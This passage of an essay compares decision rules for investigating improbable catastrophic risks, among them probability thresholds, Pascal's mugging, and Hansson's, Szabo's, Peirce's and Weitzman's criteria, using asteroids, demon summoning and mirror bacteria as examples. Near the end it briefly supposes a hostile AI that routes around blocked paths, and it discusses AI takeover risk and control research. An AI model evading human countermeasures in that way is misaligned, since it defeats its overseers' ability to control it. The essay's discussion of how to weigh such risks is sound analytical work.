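People can push any danger below a probability threshold by describing it in enough detail. Before astronomers surveyed them, each of the roughly 940 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre had about a 1 in 6 million chance of hitting the Earth within a century. A rule of ignoring risks below 1 in a million would have excluded each one, although the chance that any of them would hit was 1 in 7,000. Similarly, if people split the risk from mirror bacteria by species, laboratory and year, each part becomes negligible.

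Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that a threshold makes people ignore cheap precautions. For example, a committee might have to choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one has a minute chance of causing cancer in a child with a rare condition. If the committee ignores that chance, it has to rate the paints as equal, though the safer one is plainly better.

A tie-breaker solves the paint problem. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests that when two options come out equal, people should compare them again with the neglected risks included. He also replaces the probability threshold with one based on abnormality, meaning how much special explanation an event would need if it happened. High radon levels in an untested batch of building material would be unusual but need no special explanation, whereas they would need one if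 the batch had passed thorough tests. By this standard, people may ignore the risk of a demon army, which would overturn most of what they know about the world, but not the risk of an asteroid impact, which needs no special explanation because many asteroids cross the Earth's path.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, argue against this version too. They object partly that people should never ignore the most extreme risks. Smith replies with the example of a driver choosing between two shops. On the way to one of them, the driver is slightly more likely to hit a car carrying an envoy, which could wreck peace talks and cause a nuclear war. Smith argues that the driver should still choose by price and distance.

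Smith is surely right about the driver. But abnormality depends on what people already know, and warnings about new mechanisms often concern things they don't know. The yield of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, would have needed a great deal of explanation given what its designers knew.

In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defend thresholds as useful in practice. They observe that the debate has mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and also consider approaches that emphasise uncertainty and knowledge. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded by clarifying their argument. Their 2020 paper had already considered thresholds that vary with the strength of the evidence, and found the same dilemma at every level, because the chemical's tiny risks still add up to a near-certain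 death however well people understand it.

For speculative risks, though, it helps to consider how well a probability is understood. A threshold that applied only to well-understood probabilities would let people ignore their chance of winning a lottery, but not a danger that seemed unlikely based on a first impression.

The only defence of thresholds that Adler finds promising is that they save deliberation. An official with unlimited time and intelligence would not need one and would weight each possibility by its probability. Real officials have to leave things out. For example, infinitely many curves could describe how a chemical's harm depends on the dose, and an analyst can try only a few. But an official can't calculate exactly what a full analysis would add without first doing it, and Adler knows of no good method for deciding which short cuts are worth taking.

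### Acting and studying need different cut-offs

Even a well-chosen probability threshold for acting on a risk would be too high for deciding whether to study it. In the worked example, a perfect study was worth paying for at priors as low as 1/100,000 of the action threshold, and an imperfect study at priors as low as 1/90 of it.

Applying a threshold also requires an estimate of the risk. Before regulators apply the 1 in a million rule to a pollutant, they estimate how much of it people breathe and how dangerous it is. For a danger nobody has examined, the estimate is a guess, and an honest guess is usually far above 1 in 10 billion because the reasoning behind it could be mistaken. A threshold that low is more useful for deciding when to stop an investigation that has produced good evidence than for deciding whether to start one.

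### Pascal's mugging

Large losses can also make expected-loss calculations absurd. Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom later developed. A stranger demands $5 and threatens to kill 10⁴⁰ people if the victim refuses. Suppose the victim puts the chance that the threat is real at 10⁻²⁰. The expected loss from refusing is 10²⁰ lives, so the victim should apparently pay. If the victim hesitates, the stranger can name a bigger number.

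A 1 in a million risk doesn't necessarily raise this problem. People routinely take precautions against such risks without being thought gullible. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash as a result, but pilots still train for engine failure. The value of studying such a risk is also limited. In the worked example, a perfect study is worth at most $50 million, however frightening advocates make the danger sound.

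Pascal's mugging is suspicious because the victim invented the probability and the mugger invented the loss. Astronomers might calculate a 1 in a trillion chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, but they would base that number on measurements. The mugger can multiply the threat by a billion without offering any more evidence, and the victim has good reason to find the larger threat less believable.

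Advocates who count all possible future lives come much closer to Pascal's mugging. If 10⁴⁶ lives are at stake, a danger with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ has an expected loss of 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. By that calculation, the world should spend everything it has on one idea that is almost certainly false, then switch if someone proposes another with a larger expected loss.

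### Hansson's symmetry tests

Some rules are based on the argument for a risk rather than its probability. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed his rules for debates about nanotechnology (the engineering of extremely small devices), in which nobody knew enough to estimate probabilities. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) describes "mere possibility arguments", which draw a conclusion from only the fact that something could happen.

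Such an argument can be good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop. But people can construct these arguments without limit. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so might doing nothing, so the possibility gives no reason to choose one over the other. The same applies to the possibility of causing a nuclear war on the way to the shops, unless the driver has some reason to think one route is more dangerous.

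Hansson offers two tests for separating specific possibilities from background ones. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether an opposite result is at least as plausible and as important. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out military attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that helps prevent a war. Hansson leaves open which consideration is stronger. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the same harm is just as plausible without the proposed action. Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful invention, which means this risk is no special reason to stop nanotechnology.

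He later built the tests into a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for possible consequences that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists evaluate them, which will make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by asking whether they are new, whether their effects have limits in space and time, and whether they would disturb a complex system that is in balance.
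5. Imagine looking back on the decision later, and look for a choice that would still be defensible.

Asteroids hardly need the symmetry tests, because at the second step scientists can replace the mere possibility of an impact with a measured rate. Demons score highly on novelty and unlimited effects, so the fourth step would not exclude them, but the third does. A ritual that might summon a demon army might equally summon something that keeps demons away, and demons that powerful might come without the ritual. Mirror bacteria pass both symmetry tests, because they would almost certainly have to come from a laboratory, and chemists can make mirror-image drugs, the main benefit, without making a living organism.

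The procedure has two weaknesses as a way of choosing what to study. Its second step is itself a study, and Hansson's tests do not determine how much to spend on it. The tests also depend on honest judgements about what is "at least as plausible", because people who can invent dangers without limit can invent matching benefits just as easily.

### Szabo's tests for Pascal's scams

The computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote a harsher set of tests in 2012, part of which *Probability* (2013) reprints. He warned against "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He looks for three signs:

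- Nobody can distinguish a very improbable outcome from an extremely improbable one, such as 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion.
- Nobody can work out with reasonable accuracy what the proposed solutions would do.
- The people raising the alarm suggest no experiment or observation that would improve the evidence.

Szabo thinks asteroids are probably not a Pascal's scam. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact from data and improve the estimate with more observation, and engineers can simulate and test ways to deflect an asteroid. He approves of most of the money having been spent on looking for asteroids. Demon summoning shows all three signs of a Pascal's scam, although an investigator could at least watch people try it.

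The first sign is a good reason not to buy a countermeasure, but it is often a reason to fund a study. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The average is about 1 in 2,000, a quarter of the worked example's action threshold, and a perfect study would be worth about $25 billion. Evidence is worth paying for in this situation because, as Szabo himself stresses, a little more of it can change a probability substantially when the existing evidence is poor.

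Szabo also writes that new evidence is as likely to multiply a poorly supported probability by some factor as to divide it by that factor. This can't be right for someone who reasons consistently, because expected rises and falls have to balance, as in Garfinkel's argument. A tenfold cut must therefore be ten times as likely as a tenfold rise. Szabo does add that decreases are more likely in practice, because human imagination and bias inflate such fears.

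Szabo's main target was people who expected AI to overtake humanity. *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a 2012 forum discussion, quotes him denying that sceptics must either debunk a "quasi-plausible" catastrophe or pay for a defence against it. A reader objected that the organisation he criticised had argued that the danger it warned about was quite probable, and had rejected appeals to tiny chances of huge losses.

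Szabo, and Andrew Ng three years later, had a fair point that researchers could not run the relevant experiments, but now they can. People should reconsider an idea they set aside as untestable once it becomes possible to test it.

### Deciding what to examine first

The American philosopher and laboratory scientist Charles Sanders Peirce asked which idea to test next rather than which to rule out. He considered how much "money, time, energy, thought" a test would require, a phrase quoted in *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022). In a 1903 lecture, he advised scientists to test a hypothesis that would take two or three days before one that would take a month, even if the quicker one seemed a good deal less likely. He distrusted first impressions of likelihood because they were mostly subjective.

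Suppose a two-day test has a 10% chance of giving the answer and a 30-day test has a 30% chance. Starting with the quick test takes 29 days on average, because the slow one is still needed nine times in ten, compared with 31.4 days if the slow test goes first.

Peirce allowed exceptions when strong evidence counted against an idea. If a man claimed he could turn lead into gold, Peirce would reply that he had no time to make gold. Even then, he treated the low likelihood as one factor in whether an idea was worth the resources needed to investigate it, not as a separate reason for refusal. Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* turns Peirce's advice into mathematical models of which hypotheses deserve pursuit, and treats this as a separate question from which hypotheses to accept.

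The economist Martin Weitzman solved a more general version of the problem in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains an unknown prize, and the searcher can keep only the best prize found. Weitzman showed that the searcher should give each box a reservation value z, which satisfies

cost of opening = expected amount by which the prize exceeds z

The searcher opens the boxes in order of reservation value, from highest to lowest, and stops when the best prize found so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box.

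For example, suppose two boxes each cost $10 to open. Box A has a 50% chance of containing $50, Box B has a 5% chance of containing $500, and each is otherwise empty. Each is worth $15 on average after the cost of opening it. For Box A, 0.5 × (50 − z) = 10, so z is $30. For Box B, 0.05 × (500 − z) = 10, so z is $300. The searcher should open Box B first, although it is probably empty, because finding $500 makes opening Box A unnecessary. Starting with Box B brings an average gain of $29.25, compared with $28.75 for starting with Box A.

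Surprisingly, the rule can put a much less likely danger first if it costs little enough to study. Suppose that discovering a real danger is worth $49.9 trillion, as in the worked example. A box's reservation value is then $49.9 trillion minus the study's cost divided by the prior. For a $30 million asteroid survey with a prior of 1 in 7,000, we subtract $210 billion. For a $500 afternoon studying demons, with the earlier section's prior of 1 in 100 million, we subtract only $50 billion, so we should study demons first. If the prior for demons were 1 in a trillion, we would subtract $500 trillion. The reservation value would then be negative, and the study would not be worth doing.

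This overstates what an afternoon of investigation can show. It might be enough to dismiss demons, but it could never establish that they were real. Weitzman's searcher also keeps only one prize, whereas people can defend themselves against several dangers. If they have enough money, they should investigate every risk that is worth the cost of investigating, and the order matters only when time is short.

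Sandberg considers dividing effort in proportion to probability, starting with the biggest risks and working down towards the crazier ones. Demons would come up relatively early, but he expects investigators to dismiss them quickly. The long tail of small, strange risks makes this approach difficult. Suppose there is one danger with a probability of 1 in 100, ten with 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 with 1 in a million. From a budget of $12 million, the most likely danger gets $1 million and the next ten share another $1 million. The other $10 million goes to the tail at $100 per danger, which is too little to learn much about any of them.

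Probability is also a poor guide to where the next dollar would help most. The asteroid survey was worth funding because it was cheap and settled the question, even though the probability of an impact was far below many people's estimates for an AI catastrophe.

Funders can handle far-fetched risks better by looking briefly at many and closely at a few. Suppose they spend $100 on each of 1,000 ideas, $4,000 on each of the 50 that pass the first review, and $200,000 on each of the best five. This costs $1.3 million, whereas spending $200,000 on every idea would cost $200 million. If a real danger has an 80% chance of passing each of the two reviews, it has a 64% chance of reaching the final round.

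The weakness of a first look is that its value depends on who takes it. Synthetic biologists' early enthusiasm for mirror bacteria, despite the risks, suggests that a brief look by the right specialist can be more useful than a long one by someone else.

### Reasoning backwards from the outcome

Because people can keep coming up with far-fetched risks, Sandberg prefers to work backward from the catastrophe. Investigators ask what could end the world and what would have to happen first, rather than how one strange event might lead to that outcome. A good murder detective similarly starts from the body and the scene rather than from a suspect's name.

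For instance, most people would starve if harvests failed worldwide for several years. An asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war might cause this by blocking the sunlight with dust or smoke, and mirror bacteria might cause it by killing the main crops. By studying how long food stocks would last and how to grow food without much sunlight, researchers would learn something useful about all of these dangers, and about causes that nobody has thought of. In Barrett's model, food stocks reduced the risk from visible asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war together.

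Reasoning backwards also makes the critic's million dangers more worthwhile to study, because one study might cover many of them. A perfect study of one danger was worth about $500,000. If a $1 million study could settle 1,000 of them together, it would be worth about $500 million.

The method works best when many causes have to pass through the same few stages. It doesn't help with vacuum decay, which would destroy everything at once and leave no later stage to study. It is also less useful against a hostile AI, which could choose another route if people blocked one. Sandberg admits that many idiosyncratic risks would remain that no general method can address.

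### Where the rules conflict

The table compares the rules' results for asteroids, as they appeared in 1980, and for demon summoning.

| Rule | Asteroids | Demon summoning |
|---|---|---|
| Require evidence before paying attention | Study, because craters single them out | Ignore, or check briefly because many people believe in it |
| Ignore anything below 1 in 10 billion | Study | Ignore at 1 in a trillion, study at 1 in 100 million |
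| Ignore anything below 10⁻⁴⁶ | Study | Study in detail |
| Ignore the abnormal | Study | Free to ignore |
| Hansson's five steps | Study | Drop at the symmetry tests |
| Szabo's three signs | Study | Drop |
| Test cheap ideas first | Study after quicker questions | Check early, unless it resembles making gold |
| Weitzman's search rule | Study | Check first at 1 in 100 million, never at 1 in a trillion |
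| Effort in proportion to probability | Moderate effort | Very little effort |
| Broad, shallow first pass | Keep for closer study | Drop after a brief look |
| Reason backwards | Study with other causes of famine | No separate study |

Every rule supports investigating asteroids, so they help little in choosing between the rules. Most of the disagreement about demons is over whether to spend an afternoon investigating them or no time at all, which makes little practical difference. Only the threshold of 10⁻⁴⁶ would require a serious research programme on demons, which is a good reason to reject that threshold.

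The more important conflict is between Yudkowsky, who wants evidence before an idea gets attention, and Peirce, who would test an unlikely idea early if the test takes little time or money. Both can be right about different kinds of attention. Mortimer suffers when the police start treating him as a suspect, and in the Basque Country, priests' sermons about witchcraft led to new confessions. But a detective can quietly check whether Mortimer was out of town without harming anyone. Private checks that take little time or money therefore need very little evidence, while inquiries that are public or take a lot of time or money need more.

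The rules also disagree about the risk of an AI takeover as it looked in the early 2010s. Szabo's tests would have excluded it for lack of experiments, and Peirce would probably have postponed it because it was slow to test. Under Weitzman's rule, a prior of 1 in 2,000 and a loss of $100 trillion would have made it one of the first risks to examine. But Weitzman assumes that investigating a question settles it, and no investigation could have settled this one at the time. Szabo and Peirce therefore had the better argument on whether to try to measure the probability of a takeover, but a weaker one against research on how to control such systems.
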